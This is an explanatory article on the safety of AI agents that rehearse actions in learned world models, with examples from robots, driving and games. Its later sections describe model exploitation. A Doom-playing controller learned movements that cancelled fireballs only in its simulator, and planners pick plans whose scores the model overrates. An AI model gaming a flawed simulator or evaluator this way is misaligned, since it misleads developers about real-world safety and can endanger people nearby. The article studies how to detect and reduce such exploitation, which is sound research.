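# The safety of AI agents that rehearse their actions in simulated worlds

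## What does it mean for an AI agent to rehearse its actions in a simulated world?

A world model is a learned model that predicts what will happen after a given action in a given situation. Engineers build world models for robots, self-driving cars, game-playing programs and, more recently, software that operates websites and computers. An AI agent, meaning a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them to reach a goal, can use such a model to try out actions without performing them. It can compare several movements just before making one, or practise at length before anyone switches on the physical machine. This is attractive for machines that can break things or hurt people. However, *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an inaccurate prediction can make an unsafe action appear acceptable.

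A robot arm beside a kitchen counter might have to lift a cup onto a shelf while a person's hand rests between the cup and the shelf. A camera and joint sensors supply the arm's observations. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that chooses an action based on those observations, such as raising the gripper five centimetres or swinging left. The reward is a number that scores what happens. The designers might give +1 when the cup stands on the shelf and −10 if the arm touches the hand. Learning algorithms push the policy toward whatever earns the most reward, so they give no weight to a harm that the designers leave out of the score.

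A direct-acting agent ("model-free" in the technical literature) can learn and perform this task without consulting an explicit world model. It tries a movement in the real world, receives a reward or penalty, and adjusts. This is an undesirable way to learn when a person's hand is in the way, because a mistake could injure them.

### From one prediction to a rollout

The basic rule of a world model fits on one line:

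*p(s′, r | s, a)*

Here *s* is the current state and *a* is the action. The model returns a distribution, that is, a probability for each possible next state *s′* and reward *r*, because the world contains chance. For example, the person may keep the hand still or reach for the salt. Model uncertainty comes instead from the model's lack of data. It is high for an arm whose training recordings contained no hands, whether or not the predicted probabilities show it. In the fuller version of the rule in Wang and colleagues' safety survey, the model may also predict a separate safety cost and whether the attempt has ended.

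No sensor captures the full state *s*. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot handling a cup. An image can show an object's shape but leave its mass and friction uncertain, and a reaching arm can block the camera's view of the object. The world model therefore builds an internal estimate of the state from the history of observations and actions. This estimate may be good enough to predict reward but too poor to judge safety, because two histories can lead to the same predicted reward and still differ in the one variable that separates a safe action from an unsafe one.

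A rollout is a sequence of predicted situations and actions, with each prediction based on the one before. *Dream to Control* (2019), the first paper on the Dreamer family of agents, describes the usual procedure. The rollout starts from a state in the agent's past experience. The policy supplies an action, and the model predicts the next state and the reward. These steps repeat, and the program adds up the rewards, usually discounting later ones so that they count for less.

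For the arm, one rollout might start with the gripper closed on the cup and the hand 20 centimetres away. The first action moves the cup toward the shelf. The model predicts that the hand will probably stay still but might move, and the program samples one outcome from that distribution. This predicted state, rather than a new camera observation, is the input for the second action. After four such steps, the model predicts that the cup is on the shelf.

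Invented numbers show how a wrong prediction can change the agent's choice. Suppose the straight route has a 10% chance of touching the hand, a longer route up and over has a 1% chance, and any contact ends the attempt. The straight route is then worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10, or −0.1, and the longer one 0.99 − 0.1, or 0.89, so the agent should take the longer one. But if the world model estimates the risk of the straight route at 1% too, both routes score 0.89 before discounting, and discounting favors the shorter one. The agent then sends the arm through the space where the hand is because one probability is wrong, even though the reward and the arithmetic are right.

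### Three uses of a world model

Agents and their developers use these predictions in three ways, which leave different things behind once the machine is at work.

Decision-time planning means comparing candidate actions in a world model just before acting. Meta's V-JEPA 2 does this on real robot arms. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, first trained a video network on more than a million hours of internet video, then trained a predictor on top of it with under 62 hours of robot recordings to forecast the effect of an arm's movements. An operator supplies a picture of the desired result. The program draws 800 candidate actions, predicts the outcome of each, and measures how far each outcome is from the goal picture. It draws new candidates around the best ones, repeats this ten times, and performs the best action. Then it takes a new camera image and plans again.

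The team tried the system in two laboratories absent from the training recordings, with ten attempts per task in each. It grasped a cup in 65% of attempts and moved a cup to a new place in 80%. Octo, a vision-language-action model, scored 15% on both tasks. Such models turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements, though in this comparison Octo also worked from goal images. The samples are small, and for the moving task people had to supply intermediate pictures as well as the final one. The system's score measures only the distance to the goal picture, so it doesn't penalize the arm for anything it passes on the way, such as the hand on the counter. Each action also takes 16 seconds to compute, during which a person could easily move.

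A planner of this kind still uses its world model at deployment. It bases every action on a new prediction, so a repair to the model changes the arm's behaviour immediately.

Training in imagination means improving a policy on rollouts from a world model instead of on real experience. Dreamer 4, from Google DeepMind, is the clearest recent case. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, set it the task of finding diamonds in the video game Minecraft, a job that takes experienced players about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The agent could not touch the game while learning. It had 2,541 hours of recorded human play, and the training ran in three phases:

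1. The world model learned from the recordings to predict the next video frame from earlier frames and actions.
2. The same network learned to imitate the players' actions and to predict the reward for each of 20 tasks.
3. The policy practised inside the model. Each rollout began from a recorded situation. A further component estimated the reward still to come after the rollout's end, and the algorithm made actions more likely when they led to more than that estimate and less likely when they led to less. A penalty held the policy close to the imitation it had started from.

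In 1,000 hour-long episodes of the real game, the finished agent made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and obtained a diamond 0.7% of the time. The best imitation agent built on a general vision-language model made the pickaxe in 11% of episodes. No earlier agent had obtained a diamond after learning from recordings alone. Hafner and colleagues limited training to recordings with robots in mind, since running a half-trained policy on a physical machine is often unsafe.

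At deployment, such a policy maps the present situation to an action without generating possible futures or comparing alternatives. This is true even in Dreamer 4, where the policy processes the situation through the world model's own network. Rehearsal affects the policy's actions only through the weights learned in training. If the world model underestimated the danger of the straight route, the policy may take that route, and there is no prediction for anyone to check when it acts. Correcting the world model afterwards doesn't change the arm's behavior until someone retrains the policy.

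The remaining use is testing another policy. The policy sends its actions to the world model instead of to a robot, and the model returns predicted camera images. Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, built such a simulator from recordings of robot arms packing boxes, routing ropes and grasping mugs. It runs for more than ten minutes at 15 frames a second on one consumer graphics card. Policies that did better in the simulator also tended to do better on the real robots. The simulator can also produce training data. A person steers the simulated arm by keyboard, and a policy trained to imitate the recordings performs about as well as one trained on an equal amount of real data.

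A policy tested in a simulator need not contain anything from it. People use the test results to decide whether to release the policy, so a mistaken simulator does harm by leading them to the wrong decision. According to the safety survey by Wang and colleagues, the value of such a test depends on how independent the simulator is of the policy and on whether the simulated conditions cover the real ones. For example, if the simulator and a robot arm's policy both learned from recordings without human hands in them, the test will pass an arm that has never had to avoid a hand.

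Real systems mix these uses. MuZero, a DeepMind program for board and video games, searches its model before every move and also trains its policy on the results of the search. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues found in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) that the trained policy played Atari video games well even when the search was cut to a single simulation. By then, the policy had learned much of what the planning had contributed.

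### Kinds of world model

People use the term "world model" loosely. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), finds no consensus on what such a model should predict or how to build one. The team says the most influential recent attempt to clarify the term comes from Fei-Fei Li of the company World Labs, who separates renderers, which generate pixels, from simulators, which predict how states change, and planners, which propose actions. An agent that rehearses its actions relies on the simulator, and a program can be poor at simulating even if it is excellent at rendering.

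Simulators can be built from physical equations or learned from data. To build the first kind, engineers write down the laws for gravity, rigid bodies and contact, then fill in the masses and the friction. Its errors come from wrong values and from whatever the equations omit, such as the way a cable or a cardboard flap bends. To build the second kind, they train a network on recordings of what happened. The network picks up bending cardboard along with everything else in the recordings, but nobody can inspect it to see where it stops being valid. According to the safety survey by Wang and colleagues, a physics simulator can carry explicit assumptions about its validity, while a learned one carries assumptions about its data and how far they generalize. This matters for rare events because, as the Shanghai team notes, the most important ones, such as safety-critical failures, may never appear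 in a fixed set of training data.

Learned models also differ in what they predict. Some generate images of the future, while others predict only a compact internal state, a list of numbers that represents the scene. Assran and colleagues argue for predicting a compact state because much of an image is unpredictable and irrelevant, like the position of each blade of grass in a field. They also adapted Cosmos, a video-generating model from Nvidia, to the same robot tasks. Planning with Cosmos took four minutes per action, even with a tenth as many candidates per round, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2. With Cosmos, the arm never managed to move the cup to its new place. By their account, this was the first attempt to control a robot with Cosmos, so the failure is weak evidence about how well an image-generating planner could do. The difference in computing time is stronger evidence for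 predicting a compact state.

MuZero goes furthest in discarding detail. Its internal state has to predict the reward, the final outcome and the next move, but it doesn't have to hold enough information to reconstruct the board or the screen. That suits Go, where the score covers everything that matters. With the arm it could be dangerous, because such a model might not represent the hand at all if training never attached a reward or penalty to it.

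One advantage of images is that people can look at them. The Shanghai team accepts that perfect pictures should not be the goal, but values reconstruction as a way to trace what a compressed state has lost. Hafner and colleagues ran a similar check by having a person play inside several learned versions of Minecraft. In Dreamer 4's version, the player could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or rowing a boat. In the large version of a rival model, Oasis, the player completed five, partly because after the player placed only a few blocks, the model filled in large structures the player had never built. Each frame could look fine on its own, and the fault showed only when someone acted and watched what followed.

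### From Dyna to physical robots

In 1943, the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that organisms carry working models of the world and use them to try out actions. Sutton (1990), in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, turned this idea into a family of programs called Dyna, in which a single process worked alternately on the world and on a learned model of it, and demonstrated it on a navigation task. This early work already separated rehearsing from acting and allowed for errors in the rehearsal. A companion paper, *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*, describes planning with "probabilistic and ofttimes incorrect world models" and stresses that no planning comes between perception and action.

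In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) implemented the approach with modern neural networks. One network compressed each frame of a video game into a few dozen numbers, and another predicted a distribution over the next set of numbers. A controller with only 1,088 adjustable values chose the moves. For a game of dodging fireballs, they trained the two networks on 10,000 recorded episodes of random play, then trained the controller entirely inside the simulation these networks generated, which they called a "dream". In the real game, the controller survived for about 1,100 time steps on average, where 750 counted as solving the task. Some earlier controllers had instead learned to exploit flaws in the simulator.

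MuZero and the first Dreamer followed in 2019, each taking one of the two approaches described above. MuZero searched at decision time and matched its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules. Dreamer trained its policy on rollouts of compact states. *DayDreamer* (Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, 2022) then moved Dreamer from games to a four-legged robot, two robot arms and a small wheeled robot. Each robot kept collecting real experience while a separate process updated the world model and improved the policy on 16-step rollouts. The four-legged robot learned to walk in about an hour. Dreamer 4 collected no real experience during practice and relied instead on a much larger model and a fixed set of recordings.

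### Systems in use in 2026

Developers of self-driving cars use world models mainly to create situations that cars seldom meet. In February, Waymo (2026) introduced a simulator that builds on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose generator of interactive worlds. It produces matching camera images and lidar readings (distance measurements by laser) for scenes such as a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac or an elephant in the road. Engineers can also replay a recorded drive with a change, for instance to see whether the car could safely have gone ahead where it had yielded. Older methods that reconstruct a scene from recordings produce visual errors when the new route strays too far from the original. The learned model keeps the picture realistic by generating what the sensors never captured. This exposes a driving system to more variety, but the generated parts of the street are plausible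 guesses, so driving safely through them is weaker evidence of safety than driving safely through a street that the sensors measured.

*Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) announced in January that subscribers to Google's top AI plan in the United States could create and explore worlds with a research prototype powered by Genie 3. Google DeepMind also intends Genie 3 for training agents. At the preview in August 2025, however, The Decoder reported that agents had a restricted set of actions, sessions lasted only a few minutes, and scenes with several independent agents were not yet reliable. The last limitation matters for a robot arm that shares its counter with a person.

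Robotics developers are combining the two kinds of simulator. World Labs took over the robotics company SceniX in July 2026, and World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes the resulting engine. The team records a real task, including the robot, objects and surroundings, and reconstructs it as an interactive simulation that joins generated scenery to a simulation of the robot and its contacts. The team then varies the lighting, clutter, physics and camera position to turn one task into thousands. Policies trained only in these worlds then worked for hours on physical robots. The simulation also predicted which policies would do better on real hardware and under what conditions they would fail. A correct ranking helps a developer choose between policies, but it does not by itself show whether the best one will touch a hand once in a hundred lifts or once in a million.

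A software agent's surroundings are a web page, a file system or a database, and the world model predicts what will appear after a click or a command. This branch of research is newer. The survey *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) lists WebWorld, a large-scale world model for training web agents, and Agent World Model, which generates synthetic environments for agents to practise in. Both are used to train agents before they act on a live system.

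*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview whose later versions cover Dreamer 4, likens that agent's recipe to the way developers train large language models: train a big network on varied recordings, then improve a policy on rollouts that the network generates. In a language-model agent, however, the policy and the world model are the same network, so the forecast of what a command will do and the choice to issue it come from the same weights. V-JEPA 2's predictor, by contrast, can be tested separately from the procedure that picks the robot arm's movements.

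## Does rehearsal make learning safer than trial and error in the real world?

Rehearsal usually makes the learning period safer, but the evidence that it makes the finished agent safer is weaker. The expected number of accidents during learning is the number of real attempts multiplied by the chance of an accident in each one. Practice in a world model can lower both, because the agent needs fewer real attempts and can make its worst mistakes where nobody gets hurt. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates real-world trial and error with a self-driving car that must hit a post before it can learn to avoid posts.

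### Fewer real attempts

DayDreamer's experiments on four robots show how much real-world experience rehearsal can save. Wu and colleagues trained the robots without a hand-built simulator or human demonstrations. For comparison, they gave agents that did not rehearse a similar amount of time on the same robots.

| Robot and task | Real training time | Result with a world model | Result of direct-acting agents |
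|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot: roll over, stand, walk | 1 hour | Walked at the target speed | Learned only to roll over |
| UR5 arm: move balls between bins | 8 hours | 2.5 objects a minute, close to a person with a joystick | Picked balls up and dropped them in the same bin |
| XArm: move a soft object between bins | 10 hours | 3.1 objects a minute, comparable to a person | Dropped the object in the same bin |
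| Wheeled robot: drive to a fixed spot | 2 hours | Reached the spot and stayed near it | About as good |

The four-legged robot got off its back within five minutes and stood up about 20 minutes later. Once it could walk, the team pushed it over with a pole, and within ten more minutes it learned to withstand light pushes and to get up quickly after hard ones. The agents that learned without rehearsal might have caught up with more time, and the walking result comes from a single training run. On the wheeled robot, the world model did not reduce the amount of real-world practice needed.

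DayDreamer trained a robot for an hour at 20 commands a second, which amounts to 72,000 real actions, and an untrained policy chose the early ones. The robot repeatedly fell on its back. The team smoothed its motor commands to protect the motors and moved it whenever it reached the edge of the training area. Hours of practice also wear out hardware. Rehearsal reduced the number of real attempts but did not make the early ones safer. That risk is acceptable when a robot can get up after a fall, but not when a robot arm is working next to someone's hand.

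### Labelling dangers before the agent meets them

To make each attempt safer, the agent has to learn what is dangerous before it acts. An early method for this is ReQueST, which Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, designed so that a person could judge imagined behaviour in advance. It has five steps:

1. An agent moves about at random, and the recordings train a world model.
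2. A program composes rollouts for the person to judge. It looks for rollouts on which several copies of the reward model disagree, rollouts with very high or very low predicted reward, and rollouts unlike any the person has labelled so far.
3. The person labels each step of a rollout good, neutral or unsafe.
4. The reward model learns to predict these labels. It gives each step the reward *p*(good) × *R*(good) + *p*(neutral) × *R*(neutral) + *p*(unsafe) × *R*(unsafe), where *p* is the predicted probability of a label and *R* is a fixed value for it.
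5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the person is satisfied. The agent then starts work, using the world model and the learned reward for decision-time planning.

Reviewing the rollouts with high predicted reward lets the person catch the reward model's mistakes. If the model wrongly assigns high reward to reaching across the hand on the counter, the program will tend to generate that movement, and the person can label it unsafe while the real arm is still switched off.

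Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on a flat map with a goal in one corner and a trap near the opposite one. The agent started far from the trap during training and close to it in the test. ReQueST's agent never entered the trap. Agents whose labels came only from real movements seldom saw the trap during training, and they failed in 75% of test runs.

This test favoured ReQueST because a program stood in for the person and each state was just a pair of coordinates. ReQueST could therefore query any point on the map, including points the training agent would hardly ever reach. In a car-racing game with images, it worked best when it kept to situations that were feasible under the world model. An agent that relies on a camera has no comparable way to generate queries about a hand if its recordings contain none. Reddy and colleagues also acknowledge that the random movements in step 1 may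 enter unsafe states. They respond that one world model can serve many later tasks, so these movements need not be repeated for each task.

A follow-up from DeepMind replaced the random movements and the simulated person with real people. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, built a three-dimensional arena in which an agent collects apples without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in total exploring it and trying not to fall. The team trained the world model on recordings of these sessions. Contractors then spent ten hours watching imagined clips. For each clip, they drew a curve that rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped below zero near the edge. The finished agent compared 128 imagined routes at a time and followed the first half of the best one before planning again.

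Training this way caused 3 to 20 times fewer falls than training a direct-acting agent, which fell more than 900 times even in its best case. The falls that still happened during training were all the contractors' own. However, the direct-acting agent collected all three apples, while the planning agent averaged two.

The method of Kazantzidis and colleagues is a direct successor to ReQueST, which needed more than three minutes of computing to compose a single 50-step clip for their car-racing game. In their method, a person instead drives inside the learned simulator for five minutes, sometimes leaving the road on purpose. The program cuts these drives into clips and shows them in pairs. The person says whether each clip is safe, and picks a favourite only if both are. A preference between two safe clips counts as 0.75, where 0.5 means indifference. A preference for a safe clip over an unsafe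 one counts as 1, so training pushes the reward model harder toward safety than toward speed.

With this method, the agent entered no unsafe state while learning. An agent that acted directly spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass before reaching its best score. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the direct-acting agent was maximizing its score and had no separate limit on time spent on the grass. The count of zero unsafe states also excludes the recordings, which the researchers made by driving in the original game 600 times, sometimes taking unsafe actions deliberately.

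Researchers have applied the same idea to robots that follow instructions. In *SafeDojo* (2026), a vision-language-action model learns from imagined rollouts how well a task is going and how safe it is, without risky exploration on a real robot. In physical tests, it had the best average results of the methods compared.

### Records of accidents are scarce

These methods depend on recordings, and recordings of ordinary activity contain few accidents. Drivers and safety operators resolve most conflicts on the road before they escalate, so almost all the recorded encounters end safely. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) calls this a form of survivorship bias and reports that existing models struggle to predict how a collision unfolds. According to *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), standard benchmarks also often contain too few dangerous events, so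 a model that predicts collisions poorly may still score well.

Collecting more data of the same kind may not help. A thousand hours of video of a robot arm working beside a person could show the person's hand in every frame and never show the arm moving into it, especially if the operators are careful to prevent contact.

Rahtz and colleagues tested a version of this worry by removing every recording that contained a fall, training a new world model on the rest, and collecting new human judgments of its rollouts. The resulting agent was about as safe as before. This is probably because the world model only had to predict that the agent was approaching the edge, and people supplied the knowledge that the edge was dangerous.

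So recordings without accidents can be enough when the danger gives visible warning and the data show the approach to it. Some dangers give no such warning, as when a robot holds a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, an example from Rahtz and colleagues in which a safe state becomes unsafe almost instantly as the gripper opens. A traffic collision can also be hard to predict because it may depend on how a pedestrian or another driver reacts in the last second.

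### Other sources of knowledge about danger

Developers can give a model examples of failure by staging failures that do little damage. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest letting a vehicle roll gently into foam barriers, or having a robot drop plastic cups instead of porcelain ones. But a plastic cup bounces, so the model still has to generalize to cups that break. Even many examples of failure don't guarantee an accurate model. In *When World Models Lie* (2026), 1,286 of the 3,000 recordings used to train a model of a simulated robot arm were failures, but errors in the model still led the system to misjudge the boundary between safe and unsafe states. Developers can also use deliberately failed actions to repair a robot's existing model, as a later section explains.

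Data from other robots can help with events that look similar on any machine, such as an object slipping from a gripper. In *World-VLA-Loop* (2026), a video model first trained on simulated robots could generate failures when given faulty arm movements, including movements absent from its later training data. The evidence for those unfamiliar movements is a set of example videos, which is weaker than a measured error rate. Gao and colleagues also point out that one arm may be unable to reach a position that another reaches easily, so a path that is safe for one robot may be impossible for another.

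Web video contains plenty of accidents. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* uses real accident videos alongside routine driving to train a model that can predict both good and bad outcomes, then tests choices based on the model's predictions in staged pedestrian crossings. This addresses the shortage of accident data more directly than collecting more ordinary driving. But a world model needs to connect outcomes with actions, and a crash video usually doesn't record the steering and braking that led to the crash. V-JEPA 2, for example, was trained on internet video but also needed robot recordings before it could plan a robot arm's movements.

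### Exploring within a safety budget

The remaining option is to let the agent carefully gather the missing data itself, but an early attempt shows why this is difficult. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) describes an agent that simulated several futures for each action it proposed and replaced the action if too many of them ended in a violation. An untrained world model might label every state unsafe, which would stop the agent from collecting the experience needed to correct the model. The researchers therefore left the check off until the model's predictions of violations were no longer improving quickly, so the check did not protect the agent when it was least competent.

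Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, avoid this gap by starting with a cautious policy that is already safe, though poor at the task. Each episode has a safety budget *d*. The learning agent may take an action only if

*cost so far + predicted future cost + penalty for model uncertainty < d*

The predicted cost is for taking this action and then handing control to the cautious policy. The penalty grows with the disagreement among several networks trained to predict what happens next. If the total reaches the budget, the cautious policy takes control at once.

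The agent is allowed a wider range of behaviour as its model improves. In an invented example, the budget is 1, the cost so far is 0.2 and the predicted future cost is 0.3. An uncertainty penalty of 0.6 brings the total to 1.1, which is over budget, so the cautious policy takes over. Once the agent has gathered more data nearby, the penalty might fall to 0.1, which lowers the total to 0.6 and lets the agent try the same action.

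The agent can be bolder inside the world model. It earns a bonus for visiting situations where the networks disagree, because real data from those situations would teach it the most. If an imagined action would trigger the cautious policy, the rollout ends and the agent receives a low estimate of what that policy would have earned from that point. This encourages the agent to look for better behavior that stays within budget.

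The team tried this on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five training runs, the car roughly doubled the reward of its starting policy and stayed within the safety limit throughout. This is much stronger evidence for safe learning than DayDreamer's results, which included falls, although the task is narrow and the car started with a competent policy.

Wendl and colleagues also prove that the method stays within its budget with high probability in every episode, provided that it starts from a safe policy and its model's error estimates are reliable. The budget limits the average total cost, so it can allow an occasional collision. The team leaves limits on particular dangerous states to future work. The shortage of accident data can also make the error estimates unreliable, because networks trained on the same recordings, with no hands in them,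 may agree on a wrong prediction of what happens when the arm meets a hand.

### Safety after deployment

An agent that learns safely in a simulator can still act unsafely afterwards. Kazantzidis and colleagues trained several versions of a racing agent, and none of them left the road in the original game during training, because they practised only in a learned simulator. In ten test drives on the original game, agents that had learned from plain preferences often kept their speed in turns and ran onto the grass. The agent that had also learned from people's safety judgments slowed down and spent much less time on the grass, but scored somewhat lower. Its advantage disappeared when more than 15% of the safety-critical answers were wrong.

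Training in the real world doesn't guarantee safe operation either. The direct-acting racing agent still drove on the grass after 50,000 steps of experience there, because its reward favoured covering the track quickly. Real mistakes do have the advantage of showing the agent what actually happens. An agent that has made all its mistakes in a simulator may not encounter the simulator's errors until it is deployed.

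Developers want to catch those errors by running the finished agent in the learned simulator before release. Rahtz and colleagues could not do this reliably because their world models did not stay coherent for a whole episode and did not match the real arena closely enough.

An agent can also perform badly when its surroundings change after training. The racing agent coped when Kazantzidis and colleagues recoloured either the grass or the road, but did much worse when they recoloured both. DayDreamer's XArm had trained after sundown, and its performance collapsed in strong morning sunlight. It recovered after about five more hours of training on the real arm.

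## Why do agents find and exploit the mistakes in a learned simulator?

Every learned simulator has errors, and an agent that practises or plans inside one tends to settle on actions whose scores those errors inflate. The optimization uses only predicted reward, so it cannot distinguish an action that works from one that the simulator wrongly predicts will work. This is called model exploitation, and it requires no intent on the agent's part. It is likely because errors accumulate over a rollout, an improving policy moves away from the data the simulator learned from, and a search for the plan with the highest predicted reward favours plans whose reward the simulator overestimates.

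### The Doom experiment

The best-known case comes from the fireball game, based on Doom, that Ha and Schmidhuber used in 2018. Monsters at the far side of a room shoot at the player, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. In early practice inside the simulator, the controller found a way of moving that kept the monsters from firing in some rollouts. It could also make fireballs vanish as they formed by moving in a certain way. These movements don't have the same effects in the real game. The controller could also read the world model's internal state, which made flaws easier to find. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

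To remedy this, they added randomness. A setting called temperature controls how widely the program samples from the world model's predicted distribution. They trained controllers at five temperatures and ran each one 100 times in the real game. The table gives average scores and their spread.

| Temperature | Score in the simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
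| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random moves | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Best earlier entry on the public leaderboard | – | 820 ± 58 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers were almost perfect in the simulator but slightly worse than random moves in the real game. A developer who chose the controller with the highest simulated score would have chosen the worst of the five.

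Randomness helped in three ways. At a temperature of 0.10, the model hardly ever switched from a future in which a monster waits to one in which it shoots, so no fireballs appeared and the controller had nothing to dodge. A higher temperature restored the fireballs. It also made exploits unreliable, because a movement that cancels a fireball in one sampled future may fail in the next. Above 1.00, the simulated game became harder than the real one. Fireballs moved more erratically and the player sometimes died for no visible reason, so a controller that survived there had some margin for error in the real game.

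Too much randomness kept the controller from learning much, as the scores at a temperature of 1.30 show. Only tests in the real game showed which temperature was best. Randomness also spreads predictions out without correcting them, so if a robot arm's world model leaves out the hand on the counter, the hand will be missing at every temperature.

### Errors compound over a rollout

Each prediction in a rollout is the input for the next one. If each step is right with probability 0.99 and the errors are independent, a 100-step rollout is entirely right with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The probability is 86% for 15 steps and under 1% for 500.

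Real errors are less regular than this. Some shrink over time, as when a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl whatever its exact starting point, while others grow. If the model places the gripper a centimetre too far left, it may next predict that the gripper closes on air, and every later prediction will then assume that the cup never left the counter. Errors also depend on earlier errors, because after the first mistake the model is predicting from a situation that may be unlike anything in its training data. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes this feedback in video models for robots, where each new stretch of video depends on frames the model generated.

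In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) showed the effect with a simulated one-legged robot. They recorded 450 steps of hopping, then replayed the same actions 1,000 times in a learned model. The replays increasingly diverged from one another as they went on, and the regular up-and-down motion gradually lost its shape.

Compounding errors produce many wrong predictions. Some make a plan look better than it is and others make it look worse, so compounding doesn't by itself make predictions too favourable.

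### An improving policy leaves the data behind

A world model learns from recordings of earlier behaviour, such as a careful operator moving a full cup with a robot arm. Improving a policy means changing that behaviour. If faster movements earn the reward sooner, the policy will speed up until the arm is swinging the cup at speeds that no operator tried. The model still returns a prediction for these movements, but its training data doesn't show how the cup behaves at those speeds. A test on held-out recordings won't reveal the problem, because those recordings contain only slow movements too.

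Janner and colleagues measured this drift. They trained a model on data from one policy, kept improving the policy without retraining the model, and checked the model's error on each new version. The error grew as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data. With more data, the error started lower and grew more slowly. A large dataset therefore leaves some room to improve the policy close to the original one, but it gives no assurance about behaviour in situations far from the data.

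*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) uses a simple example to show how severe this problem can be. Past data cover treatments of every strength from 0 to 1, assigned at random. A straight-line model fits these data with an average error that can be as small as one likes, yet it recommends the strongest treatment, whose real benefit is zero. Random assignment and testing on separate data do not prevent this failure. The model's error is small on average across the whole range, but the optimizer always chooses the strongest treatment, where the model is wrong.

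The drift can also reinforce itself. *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, by Liu, Peng and colleagues, describes a cycle in which a flawed model misleads the agent's exploration, the agent collects uninformative data, and the model and the policy both get worse. The paper illustrates the start of this cycle with a single rollout, in which the predicted reward begins close to the true one but differs from it by a factor of nearly five by the last frame shown.

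Collecting new data with the improved policy can correct the mistakes it exploits. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) tested this on a simulated arm that moves cubes. The planner had learned inside a world model that predicted success for some grasps that missed, as if the cube "magically" attached itself to the arm. The researchers ran the planner in the actual task environment, retrained the world model on the recorded attempts, including failures, and then retrained the planner. On the harder tasks, success rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with one world model, and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another that needed two rounds. The researchers did not establish when exploitation would return. The method also requires the agent to act on the world model's mistakes before they can be corrected.

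### Choosing the best plan selects for overestimates

Suppose the arm compares ten routes to the shelf, all with a true value of 0.8. The model's estimate for each is off by a random amount, as often too high as too low, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The program picks the route with the highest estimate, which is the one with the largest upward error because the routes are equally good. That error averages about 1.5 standard deviations, so the chosen route's estimate is roughly 0.88 on average, though its true value is 0.8. With 1,000 routes, the error averages about 3.2 standard deviations and the estimate rises to about 0.96, while the true value is still 0.8.

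*Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the general rule. For equally good options with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation *s*, the winner's overestimate averages

*s × m(N)*

where *m(N)* is the expected maximum of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution. Decision analysts know this as the optimizer's curse. The curse weakens when the options differ in real quality, because a high estimate is then partly deserved, and Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to *The Optimizer's Curse*, found the same pattern in simulations. In the formula, *s* is then multiplied by √(1 − λ), where λ is the share of the variation in the estimates that reflects true quality. If half of it does, the winner is overrated by about 1.1*s* among 10 options and 2.3*s* among 1,000.

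When all the routes are equally good, the chosen route falls short of its estimate, but the program loses nothing by choosing it. Harm comes when the model is less accurate about some routes than about others. Suppose there are ten familiar routes worth 0.8, with errors of 0.05 as before, and 990 unfamiliar ones that pass close to the person and are worth only 0.3, with errors of 0.2. The best estimate among the familiar routes will be about 0.88. Among the unfamiliar ones it will be about 0.3 + 3.2 × 0.2, or 0.95. The program will therefore usually send the arm along an unfamiliar route, and adding more unfamiliar candidates makes this more likely. The model's errors average zero on both kinds of route, so the false optimism comes entirely from selecting the highest estimate.

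This is why *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* calls a planner "an adversarial consumer of its own model". For real planners, the arithmetic can overstate or understate the problem. Similar plans have similar errors, so 800 candidates don't amount to 800 independent draws. But planners such as V-JEPA 2's draw new candidates around the previous best ones, which concentrates the search where the estimates are highest.

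Many planners also adjust a plan directly, in small steps that each improve its predicted score. A step can do this by making the plan better or by making the model overrate it more. In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in a simulated four-legged robot walking through a maze. They saved the simulator's exact state at 720 moments, carried out the plans from each state, and compared the robot's final distance from the goal (the real error) with the distance the model had predicted (the predicted error). Ten adjustment steps cut the real error from 25.3 to 23.0. After 30 steps it was 22.8, and after 90 it had risen to 23.4. The predicted error kept falling throughout, and the gap between the two nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7. So the early steps improved the plan, but most of the later ones improved only the prediction.

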